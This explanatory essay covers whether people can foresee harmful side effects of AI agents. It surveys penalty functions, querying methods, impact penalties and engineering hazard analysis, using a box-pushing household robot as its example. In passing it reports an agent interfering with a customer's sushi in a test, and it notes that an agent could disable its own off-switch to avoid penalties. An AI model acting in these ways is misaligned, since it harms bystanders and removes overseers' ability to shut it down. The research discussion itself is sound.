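# Whether People Can Foresee Side Effects That an AI Agent Has Never Caused

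## What it means to label a harm before it has happened

An AI agent is a program or robot that chooses its own actions to complete a task. Along the way, it may change things unrelated to the task, for example by scuffing a wall or soiling a carpet. AI safety researchers call such a change a side effect. One way to prevent harmful side effects is to have people, called annotators, label them so that the agent's planning software can penalize actions that cause them. Annotators can label damage the agent has already done or damage it has not yet caused. Labeling damage in advance can prevent it, but only to the extent that people can foresee what will go wrong, and researchers disagree considerably about how well people can do this.

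Part of the literature uses "side effect" as a neutral term. *An AI Safety Threat from Learned Planning Models* defines it to include good changes as well as bad ones. Most work concerns the unwanted kind, which Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar (2021), in *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems*, define as undesired effects that occur in addition to the intended ones. Here, "side effect" means the unwanted kind unless an adjective indicates otherwise.

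### A robot, a box and a flat

The usual example comes from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), in which an agent that earns reward only for moving a box across a room will probably knock over a vase in its path. Suppose the agent is a household robot that moves boxes through a flat. A rug lies in the middle of the living room, a vase stands on a low table near the door, and somebody is asleep on the floor. Saisubramanian and colleagues describe a real case in which a robot vacuum cleaner caught the hair of a woman sleeping on the floor in South Korea, treating it as dust.

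Planning researchers usually describe such a robot as a Markov decision process, which has states, actions, the probability that an action leads from one state to another, and a reward. A state describes the situation at one moment. The task reward is the number the robot earns or loses for taking an action in a state. If every step takes one unit of time, the best policy (a rule that fixes an action for every state) is the one with the lowest expected total time.

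The description can include only what the state representation, the list of features behind it, covers. *A Multi-Objective Approach to Mitigate Negative Side Effects* (Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein, 2020) uses a box-pushing simulation in which a state consists of the robot's two coordinates, whether it is pushing the box, and the type of surface beneath it. A robot with these features can learn to keep boxes off rugs, but it cannot learn anything about vases as such, because no feature represents a vase. At best it can learn to avoid particular coordinates.

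### From a mark to a detour

A penalty function assigns numbers to harmful states or actions, and the software subtracts them from the agent's reward. In the 2020 simulation, the penalty was 10 points for pushing the box over one type of surface (a severe side effect), 5 points for another type (a mild one), and zero for other surfaces.

Someone then has to decide how to weigh these penalty points against time. Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein put the task first and the penalty second, but they allow a slack, the largest loss in task performance that the user will accept to reduce damage. The planner finds the best achievable result on the task, then chooses the policy with the lowest expected penalty among those within the slack of that result. The researchers preferred a ranking to a single weighted sum partly because time and cleaning costs are measured in different units, and partly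 because weights need a lot of tuning.

Suppose the short route through the flat takes 10 steps, 3 of them across the rug at 5 penalty points each, for a total of 15 points. The route around the rug takes 14 steps and incurs no penalty. With a slack of 0, the robot crosses the rug. A slack of 5 allows any route of up to 15 steps, so the robot goes around. With a slack of 3, the limit is 13 steps and the robot crosses the rug, even though the annotator has marked it correctly. *Challenges and Directions in Avoiding Negative Side Effects* (Saisubramanian, 2021) also illustrates slack with a minimum of 10 and a slack of 5.

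The software can calculate the smallest slack that avoids all the damage. It forbids every action that carries a penalty, solves the task again, and subtracts the original total from the new one, here 14 − 10 = 4. If the rug runs from wall to wall, no route remains, the calculation returns infinity, and the user has to set the slack by hand. In most of the simulated grids where a clean route existed, the slack was no more than 15 percent of the original total, so the 40 percent detour in the flat is large by comparison.

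*Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives "at most 20% slower than the fastest I could" as a sample instruction for how much extra time is acceptable. In the flat, that sets the limit at 12 steps, and the rug gets dirty. Saisubramanian describes an online survey, with 183 valid responses each for a robot vacuum and a self-driving car, in which people were generally willing to accept a longer route, though they did not have to experience the delay.

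The arithmetic above simplifies by treating the slack as one allowance for the whole route. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World* (Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein, 2022) applies it state by state. The planner discards any action whose expected cost exceeds that of the best action by more than (1 − γ)δ, where δ is the slack and γ, the discount factor, sets how fast later costs lose weight. With the paper's γ of 0.95 and a slack of 5, the allowance is 0.25 per step. Losses of 0.25 per step, once discounted, add up to at most 5 over any number of steps, which guarantees that the total stays within the slack. But one step off the direct line can cost more than 0.25, so the rule may exclude a detour whose total cost would have fitted within the slack.

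Other researchers make the trade differently. *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback* (Anand and Saisubramanian, 2024) multiplies the task reward and the penalty by fixed weights and adds them. If time has weight 1 and the penalty has weight w, the short route scores 10 + 15w and the long one scores 14, so the robot takes the long route when w exceeds about 0.27. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025) ranks reducing risk above efficiency. With that ranking, the robot avoids the rug even if the detour takes 1,400 steps, which is absurd for a rug but sensible for the sleeper. Ranking the task first has the opposite problem. If every route within the slack ran over the sleeper's hair, the planner would still choose the least harmful one. In their 2021 survey, Saisubramanian and colleagues themselves call the method unsuitable for safety-critical harm.

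### Marks before and after the damage

An after-the-fact label is a penalty that someone assigns to a harm after the agent has caused it and somebody has seen it. An advance label is a penalty that someone assigns before the agent has caused the harm. A 5-point penalty on the rug steers the robot the same way whether the owner entered it before buying the robot or after it stained the rug. The two kinds of label differ in how much damage the household suffers and what the annotator has to do. After-the-fact labels require at least one stained rug, which is tolerable, and one broken vase, which nobody can undo, but the annotator only has to judge something she has seen. Advance labels can be assigned before anything breaks, but the annotator has to imagine the harm.

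The 2020 work collects labels in four ways, some before the robot has caused the harm and some after. In random querying, the program picks a state and an action and asks a person for the exact penalty. In approval, it asks only for a yes or no. The robot need not have taken the action in either case, so the answer can be an advance label. In corrections, a person watches the robot, stops it when it does something unacceptable and names a better action. In the fourth method, a person demonstrates the task, and the program marks as harmful every point where its own policy departs from the demonstration. It then trains a statistical model on the marks to predict penalties for situations that nobody has marked, so one complaint about a rug can lead to a penalty on every surface of that type.

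In simulation, random querying and strict approval cut the damage considerably after 500 samples. But the annotator in those experiments was an oracle, a stand-in that returns correct answers. Anand and Saisubramanian explicitly assume, for their own method, that human feedback is accurate whenever it is available and that the human knows the true distribution of side effects. These experiments show that a planner can make good use of correct advance labels, but not that people can supply them. Saisubramanian and colleagues raised doubts about this in 2022, noting that exact penalties are hard to give and that people may struggle to approve or reject an action in isolation, because a single action does not convey what the agent is doing overall.

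### The three steps of foresight

To label a harm correctly before it happens, an annotator has to think of the outcome, predict that this robot would cause it in this flat, and judge how bad it would be.

The formal definitions in the 2022 article separate prediction from judgement. One function gives the probability that a side effect occurs when the agent follows a given course of action in a given environment. Another gives the penalty and includes a parameter for the particular user's tolerance. The definitions allow for several types of side effect, each with its own probability, but no function represents the step of thinking of a type, which somebody must do before anyone can estimate how likely it is.

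A person can manage one of these steps and fail at another. People already agree that a machine should not pull a sleeping woman's hair, and most could probably predict that a vacuum cleaner would catch hair lying in front of it. But the developers seem not to have pictured a person asleep on the floor. Saisubramanian and colleagues note that the problem emerged only after the product reached Asia, and they count cultural differences between developers and users among the causes of side effects.

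It is easy to picture a broken vase but harder to predict whether the robot will break it. An owner may dismiss the risk because the robot is low and slow, forgetting that the box in front of it is tall enough to hit the table. Or she may foresee the collision but misjudge its severity. Anand and Saisubramanian grade a vase breaking on carpet as a mild side effect and a vase breaking on a hard surface as a severe one. A lodger filling in the penalties might also not know that the vase was a wedding present.

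These mistakes affect the penalty function differently. If the annotator misjudges how severe an outcome is, the function has a penalty in the right place but of the wrong size. If the annotator never thought of the outcome, or thought of it and dismissed it, the function holds a zero, which is also what the program records for an action that someone has examined and approved. The 2024 method treats every action as safe until feedback changes its status, so a reader of the finished function cannot tell whether a zero reflects an oversight or a decision.

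### Never observed by whom?

How much foresight a label takes also depends on who has not yet seen the harm. This robot may never have caused it, though people have seen it before. The robot in the flat has never soiled the rug, but its owner has cleaned up after children and dogs, so she needs no imagination to mark the rug.

An owner who has never heard of a robot catching hair is less able to foresee that harm, but she can learn of it from records of past incidents. Oregon State University's *Negative Side Effects*, a public repository, describes observed incidents with their place and date. The 2021 survey gives another example from Florida, where a robot vacuum ran over animal faeces and kept cleaning, smearing the mess around the house. Anyone who has read about that incident can label the harm in advance, even if she might never have thought of it herself.

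The harm may also be one that nobody has ever seen. Only this kind requires foresight in the full sense, and it is hard to study because a harm no longer qualifies once somebody has recorded it. Success with the easier kinds is weak evidence of success with this one, since people who reliably label stains and breakages that their own robot has yet to cause may still do badly with a harm that is new to everyone.

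### The share foreseen

The natural measure of success is the fraction of harms that people named beforehand, out of all the harms that exist or later occur. If H is the set of all these harms and L is the list drawn up in advance, the fraction is the number of items in both L and H divided by the number in H. Suppose the robot would in time cause five harms in the flat: a soiled rug, a broken vase, caught hair, a scratched wall and a shorted socket. Before it arrives, the owner lists the rug, the vase and the wall, along with a toppled lamp, a torn curtain and a trapped cat, none of which the robot would cause. She has foreseen three of the five harms, or 60 percent. The measure gives the scratched wall the same weight as the caught hair, so someone can foresee a respectable share and still miss the worst harm. Outside an invented example, nobody has a complete list of H, so the denominator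 is always partly an estimate.

The owner's other three entries are false alarms, which also matter, because an annotator who marked everything in the flat as harmful would score 100 percent but have a useless robot. Even a few false alarms can cause harm. Suppose the owner, worried about scratches, wrongly puts 5 points on each of four squares of parquet along the longer route. That route now has 20 points, and the route over the rug has 15. Both routes are within a slack of 5, so the robot takes the one with fewer points and soils the rug, a harm that she had foreseen and marked. Some methods of collecting labels produce false alarms by design. When a person corrects the robot at the edge of the rug by sending it left, the program in the 2020 work marks every other action in that state as unacceptable, including a harmless right turn.

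### Four views

Saisubramanian and colleagues argue that nobody can anticipate every side effect at design time, so people have to encounter many harms before they can label them. Practitioners of hazard analysis, a structured procedure in which a team lists hazards before a system runs, expect it to find most of the hazards that people would miss by imagination alone. Others argue that people can name what matters without foreseeing how it might be destroyed. For example, an owner can tell a robot to leave a vase alone without knowing how the robot might hit it. Still others think that people judge well only what they are shown, and would show them simulated outcomes before the robot starts work.

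## The view that harms must be met before they can be labelled

Saisubramanian and colleagues accept that developers could anticipate or detect some side effects and deal with them before release. In practice, however, they write that "it is not feasible to anticipate all possible negative side effects" at design time, however much effort and data go into the design. Developers should therefore expect a released product to cause harms that nobody anticipated, and should give users the means to identify and limit them.

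On this view, an agent may have no information about the harm it will do, for three reasons. Identifying side effects in advance is hard in itself. Makers also sell a system for use in many settings, some unlike those where they tested it, and the effects of these differences are hard to assess beforehand. And many harms depend on what the user minds, which varies between individuals and cultures and is hard to write down precisely.

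The first reason can be explained by how agents are tested. A side effect that stops the agent from finishing its task is relatively easy to spot because the test fails, but often the agent finishes the task anyway. A robot vacuum cleaner that has frightened the cat still passes a test that checks only whether the floor is clean. The third reason gives the view less support. A designer may know exactly what the robot will do and be wrong only about whether the owner objects, and someone could ask the owner before the robot does anything.

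### Incidents on record

The documented cases all involve products that developers had already built and tested. Besides the sleeping woman's hair in South Korea and the smeared pet mess in Florida, Saisubramanian and colleagues describe self-driving cars in Boston that stopped for seagulls. The programmers had sensibly instructed the cars not to run into obstacles, but the local gulls stood in the street and would not move. The developers later added the knowledge that a car can edge forward to startle the birds. Some cars with lane-keeping systems swerved left and right several times to determine their position and rarely prompted the driver to take over. This swerving can frighten people on curvy and hilly roads.

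These incidents show that competent teams miss harms, but not that nobody could have named those harms in advance. Harms that developers foresaw and prevented do not make the news, so a collection of incidents contains only failures of foresight, and nobody can use it to calculate what share of harms developers foresaw.

The cases also differ in how much imagination it took to foresee the harm. Anyone who has owned a dog could easily imagine the pet mess. Saisubramanian and colleagues cite an August 2016 newspaper report of it whose headline quotes the manufacturer as saying "we see this a lot". The maker already knew the harm well, even though it was new to each household. The gulls are better evidence for the view, because a developer could have predicted that delay only by knowing how Boston gulls behave and connecting this to a rule that looked harmless.

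### Learning from what the agent does

If harms come to light only in use, the agent has to learn from them quickly and without exhausting the person who reports them. In *Discovering Blind Spots in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues (2018) consider an agent that learned its behavior in a simulator and must act in a world that differs from it. Their example is a driving simulator with no ambulances. A car that learned there has no feature for emergency vehicles, so it cannot tell a road with an ambulance from a road without one, and it keeps driving when it should pull over. They define a blind spot as a state, as the agent perceives it, that corresponds to at least one real state in which the agent's chosen action is unacceptable.

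The method uses the policy from the simulator and a limited set of labels from an overseer who can see the real situation. It estimates the probability that each state the agent perceives is a blind spot, and sets a threshold above which the agent should ask for help. Because many real states look alike to the agent, one perceived state can receive contradictory labels. If the overseer judges the agent's own actions, a single "unacceptable" label proves a blind spot, but many "acceptable" labels don't prove safety, since an ambulance may appear on a later drive. A statistical procedure estimates how noisy the labels are and merges them, and a classifier extends the result to states that nobody has labeled. This extension works only if blind spots correlate with a feature the agent can perceive, such as the size or color of a vehicle.

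Ramakrishnan and colleagues tested this on two simple games. In their version of FlappyBird, the bird should fly low near copper pipes but cannot tell copper from steel. An agent that never asked for help scored about −319, and one that asked at every step scored about 13. An agent that had learned its blind spots from corrections asked 21 percent of the time and scored −147, roughly halfway between the two.

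The classifier's performance depended heavily on how the labels were collected. In the other game, Catcher, the agent should catch good fruit and avoid bad fruit that looks the same to it. When the program labeled states at random, the classifier reached an F1 score of 0.99 on unseen states. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of blind spots found with the share of alarms that are correct. When the labels came from corrections, it scored only 0.46. Ramakrishnan and colleagues call the random condition unrealistic, because a person would not give feedback at randomly chosen states. Demonstrations provided no labels near bad fruit, where the agent will need them, because a good demonstrator stays away from it.

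In *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World* (2016), Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues look for the same kind of error in programs that classify things rather than act. They call an input an unknown unknown if the program is highly confident about it and wrong. For example, a program trained to tell cats from dogs using pictures of black dogs and non-black cats may learn only color, and then call a white dog a cat with high confidence.

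The search takes a collection of inputs, a finished program's answers and confidence scores for them, and a limit on how many true answers it can request. It needs no access to the program's workings or training data. It first groups similar inputs that received similar confidence scores and gives each group a short, readable description. Then it samples inputs from the groups and requests their true answers, sampling more often from groups that have produced errors while still trying the others. It outputs a set of confident errors and a description of the kinds of inputs that produce them.

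When it could ask about one in every five inputs, the search did better on the pictures than random sampling, checking the answers the program was least sure of, or checking the inputs least like the training data. It returned often to the groups of white and brown dogs and seldom to the white cats, which the training pictures had included. But it can find errors only among inputs that somebody has already collected. As Lakkaraju and colleagues acknowledge, the errors must also cluster, and the available features must be able to describe the clusters; otherwise no search does better than guessing.

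Anand and Saisubramanian let the robot choose which kind of feedback to ask for as well as where to ask for it. A yes or no takes a person little effort, while corrections require her to watch constantly. The robot is given a model of its task, a budget, and a list of feedback formats with the effort each one takes and the probability that the person will respond to it. It groups similar states and asks most often in the groups where recent answers contradicted its earlier predictions, though it always asks about at least one state in every group. It picks a format by weighing how much it has learned from that format, how likely the person is to answer and how much effort the format takes, with a bonus for formats it has rarely tried. The program uses the answers to build a classifier that predicts no harm, mild harm or severe harm for each action, and derives a penalty function from it.

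In four simulated settings, robots that learned this way did about as little damage as robots that used other querying strategies, or less. In three of the four, they also took longer to finish the task. In street navigation, the average cost of reaching the goal was 49.2, which was 36 percent higher than the 36.1 for a robot that ignored side effects, though the margin of error was wide. A robot given the true penalties from the start had a cost of 51.4, so the increase seems to come from avoiding damage rather than from learning badly. The fourth setting was the Atari game Freeway, in which a chicken crosses a road and cars that hit it knock it back. The robot's average cost there was about 1,727, against 61,661 for a robot that ignored side effects.

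In the vase simulation, however, the robot did not have to discover what kind of thing matters, because someone had thought of vases before it asked its first question. It learned from two features, whether a square holds a vase and whether the floor is carpeted, which together determine the harm completely.

### Who gave the labels

In nearly all of these experiments, a program that already had information about the harms replaced the human annotator. Ramakrishnan and colleagues trained a second program on the real version of each game until it had learned the value of every action, and it flagged the agent's action whenever that action's value fell too far below the best one's. Lakkaraju and colleagues took the true answers from their data sets' labels. Anand and Saisubramanian used a formula that always picks a safe action to simulate the person in three of their four settings.

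The fourth setting, Freeway, uses recordings of people's play and eye movements. Nobody asked the players to say in advance what might go wrong. The harm, being hit by a car, is also obvious from the game itself.

The programs had the answers to all three steps of foresight from the start, so the experiments are not evidence for or against the claim that people cannot foresee side effects.

Replacing the program with a person could change the results. Correcting an agent as it acts still takes foresight, because a person who wants to stop the box before it hits the table has to see the collision coming. If she does not, she says nothing, and the method of Ramakrishnan and colleagues records her silence as a sign that the action was acceptable. Lakkaraju and colleagues suggest hiring crowdworkers and asking several of them the same question to reduce mistakes. That would help with careless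 slips, but not with a harm that none of the workers thinks of. Anand and Saisubramanian leave studies with real users to future work.

### The first occurrence

If people label a harm only after it has happened, the label cannot prevent the first occurrence. *When a Reinforcement Learning Agent Encounters Unknown Unknowns* (2025) models this formally. The agent starts out aware of some states and becomes aware of a new one only when it reaches it. Under the model's "homeland condition", unknown states are, with high probability, worth no more than the average known state, which limits how good they can be but not how bad. If a person is injured in one of the unknown states, the agent becomes aware of that state by injuring someone.

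Waiting to meet a harm before labelling it is worst when the harm is irreversible. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, give the example of a factory robot that breaks expensive equipment because its designers wrote the wrong reward function. The designers can correct the function immediately, but the equipment stays broken.

Raji and Dobbe (2024), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, describe two fatal crashes. On May 7, 2016, a Tesla Model S on autopilot crashed near Williston, Florida, after its system failed to distinguish the white side of a truck from the sky. On March 18, 2018, an Uber test vehicle in Tempe, Arizona, killed a woman who was crossing the road outside a crosswalk. Its software had not identified her as a pedestrian. Raji and Dobbe argue that both products were effectively in public beta-testing, so failures were to be expected.

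The crashes are a strong objection to learning from failures in public, but weak evidence that people cannot foresee harm, because everyone knew that a car can kill a pedestrian. The developers had missed a particular route to that outcome. US accident investigators also put much of the blame on other failures. Uber's managers could review how their test drivers behaved but rarely did, and the driver in Tempe had been looking at a phone. In Florida, the investigators named the driver's overreliance on the automation as a key cause.

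Saisubramanian and colleagues answer this objection by limiting their approach to side effects that are significant but not safety-critical, which they conjecture make up a large share of side effects. They say that developers generally design and test AI systems carefully for catastrophic failures before release. That division of labor seems reasonable, but it relies on foresight for the worst harms, and it requires somebody to sort harms by severity before anyone has met them. That person would probably have classed a vacuum cleaner as harmless, but a woman in South Korea woke up with her hair caught in one.

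An agent can also meet harms in a simulator, where they do no real damage. But it can cause only the harms that the simulator's builders made possible. In a driving simulator without ambulances, for example, the agent's car can never block one.

### Penalties that need no list of harms

Some researchers try to prevent even the first occurrence of a harm without asking anyone to foresee it. They penalize the agent for reducing what it could still do afterwards. For example, breaking a vase rules out every future in which the vase is whole, and a program can detect that loss without a rule about vases.

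Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, compare the agent's current state s with a baseline state s′, for example the state that would have resulted if the agent had done nothing on its last step. R(x; y) measures how easily the agent can get from state x to state y. In the simplest version it is the probability of getting there at all under the best policy, and in other versions it also shrinks with the number of steps. The penalty is the average loss of reachability over all the states in the set S:

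d(s; s′) = (1/|S|) · Σ max(R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0), summed over every state x in S

The agent receives its task reward minus β · d, where β sets the strength of the penalty.

A room with five squares and one vase, which is either whole or broken, has ten possible states. While the vase is whole, the robot can reach all ten. Once it is broken, the robot can reach only the five with a broken vase, so d = 5/10 = 0.5. If avoiding the vase takes 4 extra steps, each with a penalty of 1, the robot avoids it whenever β is above 8. With two vases there are twenty states, and d is 0.5 if the robot breaks one vase and 0.75 if it breaks both. A cruder measure, based only on whether the robot can return to the baseline state, is 1 in both cases, so a robot that has broken one vase has no reason to spare the other. Some tasks need irreversible changes, such as breaking eggs to make an omelette, and the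 robot will make them if the reward exceeds the penalty weighted by β.

Krakovna and colleagues tested the idea in small grid worlds. In one, the agent has to move a box out of its way and can push it either into a corner, where it gets stuck, or to the side along a slightly longer path. Without a penalty, the agent pushed the box into the corner. With the relative reachability penalty, it took the safe path almost every time, without human feedback or a list of harms. But Krakovna and colleagues used knowledge of the harms to set the penalty's strength, β. They tried eight values between 0.1 and 300 and chose the one that gave the best results on a hidden score that already counted the harm.

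Turner and colleagues replace the states with goals. In their method, attainable utility preservation, the designer supplies a set of auxiliary reward functions, which can be random. For each one, Qᵢ(s, a) is the total reward the agent could still earn under that function if it took action a in state s and then acted as well as possible. The agent receives

R(s, a) − λ · Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)| / Σ Qᵢ(s, ∅)

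where R is the task reward, ∅ means doing nothing and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose there are two auxiliary goals, and a robot that stands still could earn 6 on one and 4 on the other. Pushing a crate into a corner leaves it able to earn 5 and 1, a total change of 4, which is 0.4 after division by 10. Pushing the crate aside leaves it able to earn 5.5 and 4.5, a change of 0.1 after division. With the λ of 0.67 that Turner and colleagues use by default, the corner costs about 0.27 and the push aside about 0.07, so the robot pushes the crate aside unless the corner saves it more than 0.2.

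The crate comes from one of their five test environments. Their full method got the best outcome in all five, while an ordinary learner without a penalty did so in two. As few as five random auxiliary goals were enough, which suggests that the same kinds of damage interfere with most goals. Here too, no person gave feedback. The researchers had written a hidden score in advance that deducted 2 points for the known side effect.

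Choosing λ is difficult in practice. In tests by Turner and colleagues, the agent never finished the task when λ was above 1, because reaching the goal ended the episode and wiped out every auxiliary value. They suggest starting with a high λ and lowering it until the agent does something useful, which at least does not require anyone to know the harms. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) adjusts λ while the agent is running and guarantees a limit on the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes. That limit still allows some of these outcomes, so it does not rule out a first irreversible one.

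These penalties also miss some harms. Saisubramanian and colleagues point out that the penalties assume the agent's state representation is good enough to measure the change. The robot in the flat has no feature for vases, so it could smash one and still reach every state it knows about, and d would be 0. Pulling a sleeper's hair might also go unpunished, since she wakes up, frees herself and leaves the robot with all its options. The choice of baseline can hide other harms. Krakovna and colleagues imagine an agent driving on a winding road, where doing nothing leads to a crash, so spilling coffee goes unpenalized when compared with that baseline.

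The penalties also apply to changes that nobody minds. Krakovna and colleagues' formula gives the same penalty for breaking an heirloom vase as for breaking an empty jam jar if each breakage rules out the same number of states. When the baseline is the starting state, the penalty can also make the agent interfere with other people. In one of their tests, the agent took sushi off a conveyor belt to stop a hungry customer from eating it. It did not do this when the baseline was the state that would follow from doing nothing on the last step. Turner and colleagues penalise increases in ability as well as decreases, because otherwise an agent could disable its own off-switch without a penalty. Krakovna and colleagues note that this makes it harder for the agent to bring about changes that people want. To distinguish the vase from the jar, they suggest giving each state a weight and learning the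 weights from human feedback. Somebody in the household would then have to say that the vase matters, but not how the robot might break it.

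## The view that structured hazard analysis finds most harms in advance

Engineers who build chemical plants and aircraft cannot wait for an accident to find out whether it is possible, and years without one don't show that it is impossible. *Hazard and Operability Study of Offshore Installations*, a survey of ten offshore operating companies by Rushton, Gowers and colleagues, points out that fifteen or so years of satisfactory operation would not show that a plant's emergency shutdown equipment is good enough, because such equipment may fail so rarely that experience is unlikely to reveal a deficiency.

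Some engineers expect a great deal from hazard analysis, in which they follow a fixed procedure to look for possible accidents before they happen. The New South Wales Department of Planning's *HAZOP Guidelines* (2011) describe questions meant to cover "every conceivable way" in which a plant could depart from its design. Leveson and Thomas (2018) write in the *STPA Handbook* that their procedure can identify, early in development, "unknown unknowns" that engineers previously found only in operation. Saisubramanian and colleagues hold the opposite view.

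### Starting from a part that fails

In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), a team goes through the parts of a system and works out what happens if each one fails. Barsalou (2024), in *75 Years of FMEAs*, dates the method to 1949 but notes that authors disagree about both the year and the organization that developed it.

Teikari (2014), in *Hazard analysis methods of digital I&C systems*, reviews the method for use in nuclear power plants. The team first draws a diagram of the system so that everyone has the same picture of it. For each part or function, the members list the ways it could fail, then the effects and causes of each failure, and enter them in a worksheet. Finally they decide what to change. Many teams also score each failure, usually from 1 to 10, for severity (S), for how often it is likely to occur (O) and for detection (D), where a high score means that people are unlikely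 to notice the failure in time. They multiply the scores to get a risk priority number:

RPN = S × O × D

The result lies between 1 and 1,000, and the team usually deals with the highest numbers first. Part of a worksheet for the robot that pushes boxes through the flat might look like this, with invented scores:

| Part | Failure | Effect in the flat | S | O | D | RPN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
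| Contact switch | Sticks and sends no signal | The robot keeps pushing after the box touches the sleeper | 9 | 2 | 7 | 126 |
| Floor sensor | Reads the rug as parquet | The box soils the rug | 4 | 5 | 6 | 120 |
| Camera | Dust covers the lens | The box hits the table and the vase falls | 7 | 3 | 5 | 105 |
| Battery | Overheats | The flat catches fire | 10 | 1 | 8 | 80 |
| Drive wheel | Jams | The robot turns on the spot and scrapes the floor | 3 | 4 | 2 | 24 |

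An owner imagining accidents would think of the vase but probably not of a sticking switch. Going through the parts list makes her consider the switch. The scores are less helpful. The fire is the worst outcome in the table, but it ranks below the soiled rug because its low occurrence score offsets its high severity. A team with time for only three items would therefore leave the battery as it was.

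According to the New South Wales guidelines, FMEA identifies single failures and is not effective at finding combinations of failures that lead to accidents. For example, a dusty camera may do little harm if the contact switch still stops the robot, and a stuck switch may do little harm if the camera still detects obstacles. If both fail at once, the robot pushes the box into the sleeper. A team that considers each failure while assuming everything else works could rate both as minor.

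The method also depends on knowing how parts fail. Teikari notes that it gives analysts no guidance in finding the failures, so the results depend on their expertise. For hardware they can draw on operating experience and manufacturers' instructions, but the ways software can fail are generally unknown. The problem is probably worse when an agent has learned its behavior by trial and error, because nobody wrote down what it should do in each situation.

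FMEA also lists only the ways parts can fail, so it leaves out harms that occur when every part works. A robot that crosses the rug because that is the shortest route has working wheels, a clean lens and a working planner. The vacuum cleaner that caught a sleeping woman's hair in South Korea was picking up what lay in front of it, as it was designed to do.

### Starting from a departure from the plan

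A hazard and operability study, or HAZOP, searches for hazards in advance. The team starts from what the system should do at each step and looks for ways events could depart from that. The method grew out of "critical examination", which managers at the British company ICI used in the 1960s to examine their decisions. According to the article *Trevor Kletz* in The Chemical Engineer, a production manager named Ken Gee applied the technique to the design of a new phenol plant, spending three days a week on it for four months. Royer, a chemical engineer, points out that engineering firms at the time relied on construction codes and safety reviews based on past events.

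SCI's *Safety first* (2016) recounts that ICI refined the method and applied it to all its processes, but courses outside the company began only in 1974, shortly after the disaster at the Nypro chemical plant in Flixborough, England. The first course was fully booked.

The New South Wales guidelines recommend a team of about five to eight people. For a new chemical plant, these could be the engineers who designed the process, equipment, electrical system and controls, along with the manager who will run the plant and an independent chairperson who knows the method. The team goes through a full description of the plant, normally a diagram of its pipes and instruments, one pipe at a time. The designer explains what should happen in the pipe, and the chairperson then leads the team through a list of guide words, such as "more" or "reverse". Each word applied to a property such as flow or temperature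 gives a possible deviation.

For each deviation, the team discusses what could cause it, what would result and whether existing safeguards are adequate. If the risk warrants action, they record the problem and assign someone to handle it. They leave difficult solutions for later, because the purpose of the meeting is to find problems. The guidelines advise keeping sessions to half a day where possible, since the work becomes tedious.

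One entry in the guidelines' worked example shows how a guide word can lead to a hazard that is otherwise hard to think of. The example is an imaginary refinery that recovers kerosene from used solvent by boiling it in a column. The team applies "reverse" to the flow through the condenser, where the vapor turns back into liquid. Even if no part fails, the column can suck in air through a vent as it cools after an ordinary shutdown. The air can then form an explosive mixture with kerosene vapor when the plant restarts, so the team suggests filling the column with nitrogen.

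The seven basic guide words can be applied to one step of the robot's task, which is to push a box across the living room to the bedroom door:

| Guide word | What happens instead | Possible cause | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| No (no part of the plan happens) | The box does not move | It catches on the edge of the rug | The robot keeps pushing and tears the rug |
| More (too much of something) | The box goes too far | The box is light and the floor is polished | It slides into the table and the vase falls |
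| Less (too little of something) | The box stops short | The battery runs down in the doorway | Somebody trips over the box at night |
| As well as (the plan succeeds, with something added) | The box arrives and leaves dirt behind | It stood outside in the rain | The rug is stained |
| Part of (only some of the plan happens) | Only some of the contents arrive | The box tips over at the edge of the rug | A set of glasses breaks |
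| Reverse (the opposite happens) | The robot moves backward | It backs away to push from a better angle | It runs over the sleeper's hand, because its camera faces forward |
| Other than (something else happens) | The robot pushes something that is not the box | The sleeper under a blanket looks like a box | The robot injures her |

An owner thinking about box-pushing would be unlikely to consider the robot moving backward. The guide word "reverse" prompts her to, and she would then see the hazard to a hand behind the robot almost immediately. Several guide words can also help people notice the same possible accident. For instance, an owner who misses the sleeper under "other than" may notice the danger under "as well as", when considering what the wheels could pick up on the way. Rushton and colleagues count this redundancy as a strength because it gives the team a second chance to notice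 the danger, but they add that it can make the meetings tedious and reduce people's interest in suggesting causes and consequences.

The guide word "as well as" comes close to defining a side effect, since the agent completes its task and something else happens too. It is also much more open than "more", which directs attention to speed, distance or force, because it covers everything that could accompany a successful delivery. Rushton and colleagues warn that some guide words are catch-alls that are hard to cover fully. They conclude that a HAZOP covers possible deviations thoroughly, but that finding the hazards depends critically on the skill of the leader and the team. A team may consider the right deviation and still fail to recognize its cause or consequence.

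A large majority of the companies in their survey had modified the published guidelines, and the companies varied in how they dealt with start-up, shutdown and maintenance, which are likely to be more dangerous than normal operation. Similarly, a study of the robot that considered only box-pushing would miss what it does when it restarts after a power cut, for example, or when somebody carries it to another room while it is switched on.

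HAZOP depends on a full description of the system and of what its designers intend. A chemical plant stays in one place, and its pipes appear on a diagram. A robot maker can draw a diagram of its robot but not of every customer's flat, and analysts using the guide word "more" will think of the vase only if somebody knows there is a table near the door. The intention also has to be specific. If the plan is only to get the box to the bedroom, a robot that stains the rug on the way has still followed it. Analysts will consider the stain only if the plan includes keeping the floors clean or if somebody thinks of it under "as well as".

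The method also relies on experience to some extent. The New South Wales guidelines suggest that the team inspect a similar plant if there is one, and say that it could consider past incidents there. The department's approval process includes regular independent hazard audits once the plant is operating, so its regulators do not rely on the design-stage search alone.

### Starting from a loss

Nancy Leveson and John Thomas, engineers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argue that a system can cause an accident even when all its parts work as specified. System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) is a procedure for finding both these accidents and those that begin with a failure. Teikari dates the procedure to 2002.

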